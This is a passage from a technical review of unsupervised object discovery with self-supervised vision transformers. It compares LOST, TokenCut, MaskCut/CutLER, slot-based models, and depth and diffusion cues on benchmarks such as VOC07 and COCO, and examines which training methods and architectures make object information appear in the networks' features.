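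All three algorithms divide the image correctly but choose the wrong side as the object. The links in this image form the same graph as before, with "dog" and "lawn" swapped, so any rule based only on the graph must choose the group of two in both images. Siméoni and colleagues acknowledge that LOST can fail on objects that cover most of the image, and suggest using the class token's attention to filter out such cases. That would make sense, because the attention map contains information about which side is the foreground that the graph lacks.

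The three rules can disagree on real photographs, which are less tidy. Suppose a large dog fills seven patches in a row, and its appearance varies so much that each patch has a strong link only to itself and its immediate neighbours. Adding up each patch's links gives 19 for the dog and 25 for five patches of plain lawn that are all similar to each other. The dog's eigenvector values have a larger absolute size, about 1.32 against 1, so TokenCut selects the dog even though it fills more of the image. A rule that takes the smaller region selects the lawn.

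In *TokenCut* (2022), Wang, Shen and colleagues extend their method to video. They also show photographs in which Deep Spectral Methods confuses a large object with its background while TokenCut finds it. The difference between counting patches and counting links probably explains part of this. It also means that TokenCut tends to select regions that are uncommon within the image, which is close to the definition of saliency.

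### How well the algorithms find objects

The usual test sets are VOC07 (5,011 images), VOC12 (11,540 images), and COCO20K (19,817 images chosen at random from COCO). Before LOST, rOSD had the best scores on VOC07 (54.5%) and VOC12 (55.3%). It compares regions across the whole image collection.

| CorLoc (%) | VOC07 | VOC12 | COCO20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-seg | 45.8 | 46.2 | 42.1 |
| LOST | 61.9 | 64.0 | 50.7 |
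| Deep Spectral Methods | 62.7 | 66.4 | 52.2 |
| TokenCut | 68.8 | 72.1 | 58.8 |

LOST improves on DINO-seg by 16.1, 17.8 and 8.6 points, and TokenCut adds another 6.9, 8.1 and 8.1. All the methods except Deep Spectral Methods use the same DINO-trained ViT-S/16, so these gains come entirely from how each method uses the network's features. Wang and colleagues list the COCO20K score of Deep Spectral Methods as 56.2, four points higher than Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues report, which makes TokenCut's lead on that set look smaller than it is.

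TokenCut's results depend little on how it thresholds and weights patch similarities. When Wang and colleagues varied the similarity threshold from 0 to 0.3, the VOC07 score stayed between 67.4 and 68.8. Weighting pairs of patches above the threshold by their actual similarity, instead of by 1, gave 68.9. Nearly all the useful information therefore seems to be in whether two patches pass the threshold. Where the eigenvector is split matters more. Replacing the mean with expectation-maximisation clustering lowered the VOC07 score to 63.0, a drop almost as large as TokenCut's lead over LOST. On COCO20K, k-means clustering did better than the mean, with 61.6 against 58.8. A difference of three or four points between discovery methods is therefore weak evidence about the underlying features.

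TokenCut's masks also do well on saliency benchmarks, which measure how well a method finds the region that stands out. On one of these, ECSSD, their Jaccard index is 71.2% before edge smoothing, compared with 65.4% for LOST. This fits the way TokenCut chooses which side of its cut is the foreground, and it is a reason to be careful about calling the masks a representation of objects.

### What changes with another network

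To test how much LOST depends on the network, Siméoni and colleagues ran it on two standard convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50. These networks have no attention keys, so LOST used features from their last convolutional layer.

| LOST, CorLoc (%) | VOC07 | VOC12 | COCO20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, supervised | 42.0 | 47.2 | 30.2 |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 33.5 | 39.1 | 25.5 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 36.8 | 42.7 | 26.5 |
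| ViT-S/16, DINO | 61.9 | 64.0 | 50.7 |

Every row relies on the same assumptions about photographs. With the supervised networks, these are enough to find an object in a third or more of the VOC07 images. The DINO-trained transformer scores about 20 points higher than the best of these networks. Neither DINO training nor the transformer design alone explains the gain, since DINO training raises the ResNet-50's score by only 1 to 4 points, and LOST scored just 16.9% on VOC07 with a supervised ViT. Siméoni and colleagues caution that the gap between the two transformers could be due to DINO's heavier image distortions as well as its loss.

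These controls are weakened by the fact that LOST's designers developed it by looking at transformer features. Siméoni and colleagues ran the reverse test with LOD, an older method designed around convolutional features. On VOC07, LOD scored 53.6% with VGG16 and 43.2% with DINO, while LOST scored 42.0% with VGG16 and 61.9% with DINO. LOD's results alone would suggest that VGG16's features contain more information about objects. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because LOD also needed a different source of candidate regions to run on DINO features, but it shows that each score depends on both the algorithm and the network.

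MoCo v3, the contrastive method that Park and colleagues examined, is an even more striking example. Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues report that, with a ViT-S/16 trained this way, LOST scores 32.5% on VOC07 and their own method scores 37.3%. Wang and colleagues got 66.2% from TokenCut after raising the similarity threshold to 0.3, which shows that MoCo v3's features can be used to group an object's patches despite the other methods' low scores.

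The same caution applies to supervised transformers. The longer paper by Wang and colleagues reports that TokenCut scored 2.4% on VOC07 with one. This is far below even the scores with convolutional networks, which suggests that the algorithm consistently selects the wrong thing, perhaps a few unusual background patches. The score is poor evidence that the features contain no information about the object, especially since a supervised ViT did nearly as well as DINO in Caron and colleagues' video test.

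An algorithm's scores can also mislead when patch size changes. Reducing patch width from 16 to 8 pixels lowers LOST's VOC07 score from 61.9% to 55.5%, but TokenCut's only from 68.8% to 67.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute LOST's drop to its fixed limit of 100 patches in the expansion step. Halving the patch width quarters each patch's area, so 100 patches may no longer cover the whole object.

### Keys, queries, values and earlier layers

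LOST and TokenCut both use keys from the last layer. Siméoni and colleagues compared keys, values and queries on VOC07 and got 61.9% with keys, 50.5% with values and 30.8% with queries. They also tried linking patches by the dot product of one patch's query with the other's key, summed over both directions. This is closest to what the attention layer computes, and it gave at most 30.8%.

The similarity that works best is between keys, but a vision transformer never takes the dot product of two keys. Key similarities can show that the patches contain information about the object, but not that the network groups the patches in the same way when it processes the image.

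The poor result for queries may also be due more to LOST than to the queries themselves. Five variants involving queries all scored between 29.9% and 30.8%, so they seem to have failed for the same reason. The queries may have a large component in common. Nearly all their dot products would then be positive, so LOST would link nearly every patch to every other and draw a box around most of the image, whatever else the queries contained.

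Rawlekar and colleagues examined queries, keys and values without this zero threshold and found object information in all three. Their method, Object-DINO (2026), computes three tables of patch similarities for every head in every layer, one from each kind of vector, and averages them. Each table holds $\mathrm{softmax}(\tilde r \tilde r^{\top}/\tau)$, where the rows of $\tilde r$ are the patches' vectors scaled to length 1. They set $\tau$ to 60. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the largest entry in a row is at most about 3% larger than the smallest, and the result is close to a plain average of the similarities.

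Object-DINO groups the heads by these averaged tables and keeps the object-centred group, which includes many heads from layers 8 to 10. Four heads from the last layer, layer 11, fall mostly outside this group. In Rawlekar and colleagues' example, two of them miss parts of a man and the other two include a large part of the background.

Finally, they replaced the last-layer keys in TokenCut with the averaged similarities of the selected heads. With DINOv3, CorLoc rose from 26.0% to 30.8% on VOC07, from 30.3% to 36.0% on VOC12 and from 19.8% to 23.4% on COCO20K. With DINOv2, it rose from 16.2% to 25.7%, from 18.3% to 30.7% and from 11.9% to 19.7% on the same datasets. Most of DINOv3's gains came from adding heads in earlier layers, which contributed 3.3, 4.6 and 2.9 points. Selecting heads within the last layer contributed the other 1.5, 1.1 and 0.7 points.

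This is reasonable evidence that earlier layers contain useful information that is missing from the last layer's keys. It is weaker evidence for the method of selecting heads, because the published ablation doesn't compare the chosen heads with all the heads of layers 8 to 11. The evidence on keys, queries and values is also indirect, because the comparison measured how well each served to select heads. Averaging all three worked best, followed by keys alone, then values, then queries.

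The baselines are a larger concern. Rawlekar and colleagues measured gains only on the newer models, where TokenCut starts from a low score, and even their best VOC07 result is less than half of what the original DINO reaches with plain TokenCut. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) got between 39.6% and 47.7% on VOC07 using TokenCut with the last-layer keys of DINOv2 and DINOv3, well above the Object-DINO results. In the DINOv3 report, Siméoni and colleagues got 66.1% from the largest model by using its output features instead of keys. It is unclear whether earlier layers would improve a baseline that already works well.

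### One object, in one piece

These algorithms assume that every image contains an object. LOST starts from the patch with the fewest links, and TokenCut uses the second eigenvector. Every image has both, so the algorithms will draw a box even on a photograph of an empty field. CorLoc doesn't measure this error, because it only checks whether a box matches an annotated object. TokenCut also sometimes draws its box around a prominent object that the annotators didn't mark, which counts as a failure even though the algorithm worked as intended.

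The requirement that the object be in one piece bears more on whether the network represents individual objects. Suppose two similar dogs stand at opposite ends of a lawn. Their patches resemble each other, so the graph groups them together. LOST still draws its box around only one dog, because it discards every part of the mask that doesn't touch the seed's region. Siméoni and colleagues say this is why LOST can separate objects of the same class when they don't overlap. The separation comes from a rule about neighbouring patches that the designers added, and the similarities alone may not distinguish the dogs.

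The same rule causes errors when something hides the middle of an object. If a post divides a dog into two visible parts, both parts may be in the mask, but the box will enclose only one. Wang and colleagues list such occlusion and overlapping objects among the failures of both LOST and TokenCut. Later methods can find several objects per image, either by repeating the cut, as MaskCut does, or by training a detector on the discovered boxes.

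Video shows more directly what the similarities group together. In one clip, Wang and colleagues tried to segment a person moving in front of spectators. With image features alone, the mask covered all the people, because their patches had similar features. Adding features from optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between frames, isolated the moving person. At least in that clip, the image features grouped patches by type of object, and motion was needed to separate one person from the others. Across DAVIS, the mean Jaccard index was 62.2% with image features, 63.1% with flow features and 76.7% with both, after a step that refined the edges.

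CorLoc can hide this kind of grouping. In the scene with two brown horses, a mask that merges both animals produces a single box running from the farther horse's head to its rump. An annotator's box for the farther horse alone would span the same two points, so the two boxes would overlap almost completely. The image would count as a correct localisation of one horse, even though the algorithm had merged the two.

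## Trained detectors: from one object per image to several

LOST and TokenCut return one box per image, however many objects it contains. To find more objects, researchers use these boxes to train an object detector, a network that outputs a list of boxes for an image, each with a confidence score. Siméoni and colleagues ran LOST on every image in a collection, labeled every box "foreground", and trained a standard detector on them. Such a detector is class-agnostic, meaning it locates objects without naming their categories.

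The detector was more accurate than the boxes it had learned from. CorLoc rose from 61.9% to 65.7% on VOC07, from 64.0% to 70.4% on VOC12 and from 50.7% to 57.5% on COCO20K. The detector was trained and tested on the same images but never saw an annotation. It could also find several objects in an image, although each training image had only one box.

Training a detector also improves results for discovery methods that don't use DINO's features. When Siméoni and colleagues trained detectors on boxes from two such methods, rOSD and LOD, scores rose by 2.7 to 7.0 points, compared with 3.8 to 6.8 for LOST.

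### Scoring several objects

CorLoc does not count a second object found in an image, so work on multiple objects mostly uses average precision (AP). To compute AP, researchers check predictions in order of confidence, highest first. A prediction is correct if its Jaccard index with an annotated object reaches a threshold and no earlier prediction has matched that object. Precision is the share of predictions so far that are correct. AP is the average, over all annotated objects, of the precision when each object is matched, with zero for each object missed.

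Suppose an image has four objects and a detector makes three predictions, of which the first and third are correct. Precision is 1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so AP is roughly (1 + 2/3 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.42. AP50 uses a threshold of 0.5, while plain AP averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Average recall (AR) is the share of objects found, averaged over the same ten thresholds, and ignores false predictions.

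Merging two touching horses into one mask lowers AP but may not lower CorLoc. The mask can match at most one of the horses, and if they are the same size, its Jaccard index with either is only 0.5.

### MaskCut and CutLER

In *Cut and Learn for Unsupervised Object Detection and Instance Segmentation*, Wang, Girdhar and colleagues (2023) extended TokenCut to several objects per image. They call the cutting algorithm MaskCut and the whole system, including the detector, CutLER.

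1. **Cut.** A DINO-trained ViT-B/8 processes the image at 480 × 480 pixels, which gives 3,600 patches. The algorithm then divides the patches into two groups as TokenCut does.
2. **Choose a side.** MaskCut picks the object's side by TokenCut's rule, but that side should also contain fewer than two of the image's four corners.
3. **Hide the object.** MaskCut sets the keys of the patches it has found to zero, which leaves them with only the tiny minimum link to every other patch.
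4. **Cut again.** The procedure repeats for up to three masks, and a separate step sharpens their edges.
5. **Train a detector.** The masks from ImageNet's 1.3 million images become the training labels.
6. **Retrain.** The detector processes the training images, and its confident predictions join the labels, replacing any old masks they largely overlap. CutLER does this three times.

The corner rule adds information that the similarity graph lacks, but it relies on an assumption about how people take photographs. It can help when a dog fills most of the picture without reaching the corners.

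The normalisation prevents the next cut from splitting off the hidden patches as a group, even though they have almost no links. If they make up a quarter of the image, three quarters of their small total link weight goes to the other patches, so separating them gives a normalized cut of at least 0.75, while separating a distinct object from its surroundings gives a value close to zero.

CutLER makes two changes to the detector's training to help it learn from incomplete labels. Training normally penalizes a detector for any prediction that matches no label, which would teach it to ignore the objects MaskCut missed. CutLER's DropLoss rule removes this penalty when the prediction barely overlaps any label (a Jaccard index of 0.01 or less). CutLER also cuts out labelled objects, shrinks them at random and pastes them into other training images.

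Wang, Girdhar and colleagues measured what each stage contributes on COCO's validation images:

| Stage | Mask AP50 (%) |
|---|---|
| TokenCut, no detector | 4.9 |
| Detector trained on TokenCut's masks | 13.5 |
| MaskCut's masks instead | 15.8 |
| With DropLoss | 16.6 |
| With copy and paste | 17.7 |
| With retraining (CutLER) | 18.9 |

Training a detector on TokenCut's single masks gives the largest gain, 8.6 points. Replacing those masks with MaskCut's multiple masks adds only 2.3. Some of the larger gain comes from removing TokenCut's limit of one mask per image. Feng, Gao and Li (2025) report in *Enhancing Object Discovery for Unsupervised Instance Segmentation and Object Detection* that these images contain 7.4 annotated objects on average, so one mask per image can find at most about 14% of them. But MaskCut without a detector also scores just 4.9, even though it can produce three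 masks per image.

### How a detector improves on its labels

Many of the errors in the masks vary from image to image. One mask omits a dog's tail, and another includes some lawn. A detector can't predict random errors from the image, so it tends to learn what the labels have in common. For example, if the left edges of the boxes around a hundred similar dogs scatter on both sides of the true edge, the best single prediction is near the middle, which is more accurate than most of the boxes. Consistent errors don't average out, so if the masks usually merge touching sheep, the detector learns to merge them too.

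A detector also examines many regions of an image separately, and a dog looks much the same whether it is alone or one of five. This helps explain how training on single objects can produce a detector that finds several. ImageNet suits this training because its validation images have only 1.6 annotated objects on average, so few objects go unlabelled. The detector's confidence scores also help its AP, which depends on the order of the predictions.

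Masks that score higher don't always produce a better detector. In a comparison by Feng and colleagues, VoteCut, which combines six DINO models, averaged 8.9 masks per COCO image and scored 9.3 in mask AP50, while their own algorithm, CutOnce, averaged 1.8 masks and scored 7.0. But COLER, the detector trained on CutOnce's masks, scored 20.1, and CuVLER, which was trained on VoteCut's, scored 19.3. Feng and colleagues attribute this to VoteCut's many inaccurate masks, although the two training procedures also differ.

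A detector's success is rather indirect evidence about the vision transformer. CutLER uses the transformer only to make labels, and the finished detector, which contains a convolutional network, processes new photographs without it. The detector is already designed to find separate objects with a box each, and the pasted objects give it examples of overlapping things with known separate masks. CutLER does show that DINO's features can produce masks that are right often enough to start this training.

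The process doesn't depend on ImageNet's centred subjects either. Wang, Girdhar and colleagues trained both DINO and CutLER on the same number of images from YFCC, a collection not centred on objects, and mask AP50 fell only from 17.7 to 16.3. It fell to about 12 when DINO was trained on one collection and CutLER on another, and it remains unclear why.

### Dividing the features among slots

A different approach trains a module to divide DINO's patch features among a fixed number of vectors, called slots. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (Seitzer et al., 2022) introduced one such model, DINOSAUR, which uses seven slots for COCO images.

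Each slot starts as a random vector and attends to the patches. In ordinary attention the softmax runs over the patches, but here it runs over the slots. If $s_{ik}$ measures how well patch $i$ matches slot $k$, the slot's share of that patch is

$$a_{ik} = \frac{e^{s_{ik}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}.$$

A patch's shares sum to 1, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. Each slot then updates its vector using the patches, weighted by its share of each, and these steps repeat several times. A decoder then reconstructs the DINO features of all the patches from the slots alone, and the loss is the squared error. One vector can describe a set of similar patches more accurately than a mixed set, so training favours slots that each cover a uniform region.

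Slots built from the same DINO features can correspond more closely to individual objects or to whole categories, depending on the decoder added later. Seitzer and colleagues compared a simple decoder, which reconstructs the features from each slot separately and then combines the results, with a transformer that uses all the slots together. For each annotated region, they took the Jaccard index of the best-matching mask, then averaged these scores. On COCO, the simple decoder scored 27.7% for individual objects and 30.9% for whole categories, while the transformer scored 31.6% and 39.7%. The transformer's masks fit better on both measures, but its advantage is larger for categories, and it more often puts several objects of one kind into the same slot.

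The source of the features matters less. With MoCo v3 or MAE features as the target, the score for individual objects was 28.1%, compared with 27.9% for DINO in the same test, but LOST scored far lower with MoCo v3 than with DINO. The slot module still can't find objects without such features as its target. When Seitzer and colleagues had it reconstruct pixels instead, it divided the images into stripes, even with a DINO-trained network as its input stage.

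Choosing the number of slots is also a problem, because too many split objects into parts and too few make several objects share a slot. Later models keep the basic design. According to *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (2025), *SPOT* adds a stage in which the decoder's masks train the slot module, much as CutLER retrains on its own output. *A Hyperbolic Perspective on Hierarchical Structure in Object-Centric Scene Representations* (2026) examines several slot models built on DINOv2 features.

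### Adding depth to separate touching objects

MaskCut tends to merge touching objects of the same category. In *CutS3D*, Sick, Engel and colleagues (2024) give the example of tennis players standing one behind another, whom MaskCut covers with a single mask. Their method uses a depth network trained on sensor data to estimate the distance to each part of the scene, places the mask's patches as points in three dimensions, and splits the mask where there are gaps between the points. The resulting detector scores 10.7 mask AP on COCO's validation images, compared with 9.7 for CutLER.

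Little of this gain comes from the depth-based cut. In a version of CutLER using the same image features as CutS3D, adding the cut raised AP only from 9.4 to 9.5. Strengthening the similarity graph at depth edges brought it to 9.8, using depth to judge which labels were reliable brought it to 10.2, and further retraining added the rest. Perhaps few COCO objects need such a cut, or the detector doesn't learn to make the same separation. Feng and colleagues saw the second problem with CutOnce, which sometimes separated neighbouring objects that were then merged by the detector trained on its masks.

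Depth helps more when the task is to find one object. *DADO* (Gonzalez, Talavera and Radeva, 2025) combined DINO's class-token attention with layers of similar depth and raised CorLoc on VOC07 from 61.6% to 78.3%, but its average precision for finding all the objects was only 6.2%. The method also has trouble separating a horse from its rider when both are at the same distance.

### Edges from diffusion models

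Text-to-image diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into pictures step by step, offer another cue. They contain self-attention layers, so each position in an image has its own attention map. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TRACE*, select the step at which these maps change most. At that step, positions on one object have nearly identical maps, while the maps differ sharply across the border between two objects. TRACE scores each position by

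$$D(A_{\text{below}} \parallel A_{\text{above}}) + D(A_{\text{right}} \parallel A_{\text{left}}),$$

where $A$ is the attention map of the neighbour on that side and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. High scores mark edges. A trained network fills the gaps in them, and the edges then separate merged masks and rejoin fragments.

With these edges, CutLER's mask AP on COCO's validation images rose to 12.8. It had been 9.7 in the original results and 8.7 in a rerun by Jo and colleagues. They argue that DINO-style features reflect similarity across images and don't separate individuals within one image.

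Jo and colleagues' direct comparison is less decisive. They started from ProMerge, which groups DINO features and scores 3.1 AP on an earlier COCO set. Edges from diffusion models raised AP to between 6.8 and 8.3, while edges from DINOv3 gave 4.3 and those from DINOv2 gave 2.6. But the paper lists the non-diffusion models as using only the edge score, and a diffusion model without the trained gap-filling network reached only 4.8. If the DINOv3 test also left out this network, the difference between the two kinds of features is small. Jo and colleagues also didn't test the original DINO, and text-to-image models learn from captions, which DINO never sees.

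The gains from depth and diffusion still suggest that DINO's features only weakly indicate the border between two objects of the same category. The features are much better at distinguishing categories. In *Reference-Based Category Discovery*, Li, Fu and Liu (2026) even train a detector using similarities between DINOv2 features in place of category labels.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

On COCO's validation images, detectors trained without object annotations mostly remain near 10 in mask AP:

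| Method | Addition to DINO features | Mask AP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| COLER | boundary rule within a single cut | 9.6 |
| CutLER | repeated cuts | 9.7 |
| CuVLER | votes from six DINO models | 9.8 |
| CutS3D | estimated depth | 10.7 |
| CutLER with TRACE | diffusion edges | 12.8 |

CutLER does much better on large objects, where it scores 24.3, than on medium ones (8.8) or small ones (2.4). On UVO, a video benchmark with densely annotated frames, it scores 10.1 in mask AP. SOLOv2, a detector trained with annotations, scores about twice that (21.4) when trained on COCO, but only 7.1 when trained on LVIS, another annotated dataset.

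The gap looks smaller in average recall. *Diffuse2Seg* (Hümmer, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) allowed each method 1,000 masks per image and compared the methods with SAM, a supervised model trained on 11 million images with over a billion masks. The paper's own method forms masks by spreading a grid of points through a diffusion model's self-attention, then trains a segmentation network on those masks.

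| Average recall (%) | COCO | LVIS | SA-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, supervised | 49.6 | 46.1 | 60.8 |
| CutLER | 28.1 | 20.2 | 17.0 |
| SOHES, DINO features | 30.5 | 29.1 | 33.3 |
| Diffuse2Seg, without CutLER's masks | 37.4 | 36.9 | 43.5 |
| UnSAM, DINO features and CutLER | 41.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Diffuse2Seg, with CutLER's masks | 40.7 | 39.0 | 46.6 |

SAM was trained on SA-1B, which partly explains its lead there. Methods that propose many regions also have an advantage on recall. UnSAM outlines parts as well as whole objects. When Sick and colleagues tested its released model on COCO, it scored 3.6 mask AP, far below CutLER's 9.7. COCO doesn't annotate a jacket separately from the person wearing it, so a perfect mask of the jacket counts as an error under AP.

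### Crowds, fragments and objects that don't stand out

Crowded scenes remain difficult. Yang, Zhang and Yang (2025), in *unMORE*, report that all the other methods they tested collapse on such images. Their system does better by explicitly learning representations of object centres and boundaries, which again adds structure that image features alone seem not to provide. Feng and colleagues note that COLER still fails on heavily overlapping and partly hidden objects.

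A method that starts from salient objects can also miss everything else. Hümmer and colleagues point out that UnSAM looks for parts inside objects that CutLER has found, so it can miss the parts of any object that CutLER misses. Their diffusion-based masks match more of the medium and large regions in SA-1B than UnSAM's masks do, but fewer of the small ones (2.6% against 5.7%).

*ProGuT* (2026) reports an extreme case. On CanaTree100, a set of 100 forest images with annotated tree trunks, MaskCut, CutLER and CuVLER all score below 1% AP50. ProGuT reaches 34.2% by using geometry to select trunks, and a supervised system reaches 69.4%. ProGuT isn't fully unsupervised, because it takes its masks from SAM 2, which was trained on annotated masks.

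Unfamiliar training data can't be the whole explanation, because MaskCut also fails, and it trains no detector. Its limit of three masks per image would hurt it in a forest, but its method of selecting objects probably hurts it more. Trunks resemble one another and often run from one edge of the image to the other, so no trunk is the unusual, compact region that a normalized cut tends to pick out.

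## Controlled comparisons: which training and which architecture produce the effect

Object discovery methods start from a trained network, so their results don't explain why the network contains information about objects. The usual explanation is that the effect comes from combining self-supervised training with a transformer. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) repeats this explanation, saying that the effect doesn't appear with supervised training or in convolutional networks, although special methods can extract similar information from self-supervised convolutional networks.

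The supervised half of this claim rests largely on one comparison, in which Caron and colleagues measured scores of 27.3 for a supervised ViT-S/16 and 45.9 for one trained with DINO. The two networks differed in their loss and also in how their training images were cropped and distorted. Finding the cause requires changing one factor while keeping the rest fixed, and few studies do this.

### Other ways to train without labels

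In an appendix to the original DINO paper, Caron and colleagues scored the attention masks of ViT-S/16 networks trained with three other self-supervised methods, and of a DINO network trained without the small crops.

| Training of ViT-S/16 | Jaccard index on VOC12 (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised | 27.3 |
| DINO without small crops | 45.1 |
| DINO | 45.9 |
| MoCo v2 | 46.3 |
| SwAV | 46.8 |
| BYOL | 47.8 |

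MoCo v2 is contrastive. SwAV groups crops into clusters and trains the network to predict one crop's cluster from another crop. BYOL matches the summaries of two crops, as DINO does, but without applying a softmax to them. All three score slightly higher than DINO, so nothing specific to DINO's recipe seems necessary for the effect. SwAV doesn't even use a running-average teacher, at least as Caron and colleagues ran it elsewhere in the paper.

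Here too, better masks do not always come with better classification. BYOL has the best masks, but a nearest-neighbour classifier on its summaries reaches only 66.6% on ImageNet, against 72.8% for DINO. All five self-supervised networks are trained with a loss that compares summaries of random crops of the same photograph.

Giakoumoglou, Floros and colleagues (2026), in *ViTAMINS Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers with Synthetic Hard Negatives*, reached a similar result with a newer contrastive method. They left out DINO's small crops, centring and sharpening, but kept a running-average second network. If $q$ is the summary of one crop, $k$ the summary of another crop of the same photograph, and each $n$ the summary of a different photograph, the loss is

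$$-\log\frac{e^{q\cdot k/\tau}}{e^{q\cdot k/\tau}+\sum_n e^{q\cdot n/\tau}}.$$

The loss is small when $q$ is much closer to $k$ than to any $n$. The method keeps 4,096 summaries of other photographs and adds 768 artificial ones that are harder to tell apart from $q$. Some of these are mixtures of $q$ and an $n$. If $q$ and $n$ have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a mixture of 40% $q$ and 60% $n$ has a similarity of 0.8 to $q$.

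The resulting attention maps pick out details such as a bear's head and claws. However, Giakoumoglou and colleagues judged the maps by eye, and the maps of their two baselines, BYOL and MoBY, also separate foreground from background. MoBY is the same contrastive method without the artificial summaries, so the summaries may sharpen the maps, but they don't create the effect. The paper also says that emergent segmentation was previously considered exclusive to self-distillation methods like DINO, but the scores for MoCo v2 and SwAV had already contradicted this in 2021.

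Its numbers come from the video tracking test. The new method scored 44.3 with ViT-S/16, MoBY scored 42.2, and a DINO network that Giakoumoglou and colleagues retrained for 300 epochs without small crops scored 39.1. The published DINO network, which had longer training and small crops, scored 61.8. A difference in evaluation, rather than training, could account for much of the gap between the two DINO networks, because scores on this test depend heavily on how finely the frames are divided into patches. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) scored the same released DINO ViT-S/16 at 32 with its normal patch grid and at 61 with a grid twice as fine.

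### Layer by layer: where supervised networks fall behind

Walmer and colleagues instead asked whether the supervised network has a good attention map in any layer or head. They took six released ViT-B/16 networks: a supervised one, CLIP, DINO, MoCo v3, MAE and BEiT, which learns to predict a code for each hidden patch. In every head of every layer, they kept the patches that hold 60% of the class token's attention. They compared these masks with hand-drawn ones for 5,294 photographs from PartImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with outlined object parts, and reported the best head for each layer.

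In all six networks, the overlap levels off around layers 3 to 6. MoCo v3, MAE and BEiT reach levels comparable with DINO's. The supervised network and CLIP are also fairly close in the early and middle layers, but their overlap then drops well below DINO's in the late layers. The usual comparison uses only the last layer, so it misses the earlier layers where the supervised network's class token does attend to the foreground.

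The MAE result is some evidence against the view that the effect comes from matching whole-image summaries, because MAE's loss has no image-level term.

Taking the best of twelve heads is generous, though. Walmer and colleagues also show maps from the first head of each network's last layer, and in those BEiT's attention doesn't match the object well. Centred photographs could also inflate the scores, because a head that always marked the middle of the picture would overlap many of the objects in PartImageNet, and the study doesn't include that baseline. This is less of a worry because the results are very similar on 5,000 COCO photographs, which show more varied scenes.

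In the late layers of the supervised network and CLIP, a few patches receive high attention. Their positions seem arbitrary and change from image to image, but within an image the same patches stand out across many heads and layers, whether the query comes from the class token or a patch. Walmer and colleagues suggest that these networks have finished processing the layout by this point and use the remaining layers to determine the label or caption.

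Two other measurements fit this idea. The first compares what each attention layer adds to the tokens with what the skip connection carries past it. In the supervised network and CLIP, the two are similar in the early layers and become very different at about the depth where the odd patches appear. DINO and MoCo v3 show no such change. The second is the video tracking test, which Walmer and colleagues ran on the patch features of every layer, using the finer grid.

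| ViT-B/16 network | Best layer of 12 | Video tracking score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 8 | 59 |
| CLIP | 9 | 60 |
| DINO | 12 | 60 |
| MoCo v3 | 11 | 61 |
| MAE | 12 | 54 |
| BEiT | 9 | 58 |

With 16-pixel patches, the supervised network's eighth layer is about as good for tracking as DINO's last. With 8-pixel patches, DINO still leads, 73 to 68. Walmer and colleagues also averaged the patch features inside each COCO object and checked whether objects of the same category formed clusters. The supervised network and CLIP did best by far on this measure. So supervised networks still encode what is where, and supervised training mostly changes where in the network that information is easy to reach.

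These are still comparisons between downloaded networks, which differ in more than their loss. The supervised network was trained on the larger ImageNet-21k and then on ImageNet, with its own set of distortions, including Mixup, which blends photographs. Mixup can't be the only cause of the odd patches, because the small supervised networks were trained without it and also have them. But the study can't separate the effect of labels from the effects of the other differences between the networks.

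One of its appendix results comes closer to a controlled test. CLIP with 32-pixel patches gets the same kind of training as CLIP with 16-pixel patches, but divides an image into 49 patches instead of 196. Its late attention maps contain centred blobs much like DINO's, and they overlap with objects much better than the 16-pixel model's do. Training on captions therefore doesn't always ruin the late maps. Walmer and colleagues suspect that the odd patches are a sign of overfitting.

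Training without labels doesn't always prevent high-attention artefacts. In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) found them in the average attention maps of DINOv2, which is trained without labels, as well as in those of CLIP and a supervised DeiT III network. Their maps of a DINOv2 network with registers were cleaner.

### CRATE: keep the labels, change the architecture

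In *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network trained with labels can develop DINO-like maps in its last layers, which would mean that self-supervision isn't strictly necessary. They used CRATE, a relative of the vision transformer whose layers are derived from a mathematical objective.

The derivation assumes that an image's tokens lie close to a few low-dimensional subspaces, a little like points in a room that all lie near one of several flat sheets. Write $Z$ for the tokens, as columns of a matrix, and $U_1, \dots, U_K$ for bases of the subspaces. The coding rate $R(Z)$ is roughly the number of bits per token needed to describe the tokens to a fixed precision. A second quantity, $R^c(Z; U)$, bounds the number of bits needed to describe their projections onto the subspaces. Each layer should increase

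$$R(Z) - R^c(Z; U) - \lambda\lVert Z\rVert_0,$$

where the last term counts the entries that aren't zero. The value is high when the tokens are varied as a whole, tightly packed within each subspace, and mostly made of zeros.

Yu and colleagues increase it in two steps. The first reduces $R^c$ by an approximate step of gradient descent, and this step happens to look like attention. With $P_k = U_k^{\top}Z$ for the tokens' projections onto subspace $k$, head $k$ computes

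$$P_k\,\mathrm{softmax}(P_k^{\top}P_k).$$

A single matrix replaces the query, key and value matrices, so the attention between two patches depends on how similar their projections are.

For example, suppose a head projects two dog patches to (2, 0) and (2, 1) and a lawn patch to (−2, 0). The first dog patch has dot products of 4, 4 and −4 with the three patches, so it gives each dog patch about half of its attention and the lawn almost none. Its output is about (2, 0.5). The second dog patch has dot products of 4, 5 and −4, so it gives the dog patches weights of about 0.27 and 0.73. Its output is about (2, 0.73). The dog patches' projections were 1 apart, but their outputs are only about 0.23 apart. In the derivation, the layer then moves each token part of the way towards its output, so similar patches become more similar.

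The second step expresses each token as a combination of directions from a learned dictionary and sets the small coefficients to zero. It replaces the part of an ordinary layer that processes each token separately.

The object discovery method LOST works best with dot products between keys, even though an ordinary vision transformer never computes them. CRATE's attention computes this kind of product, so a discovery algorithm applied to CRATE would use a similarity that the network also uses.

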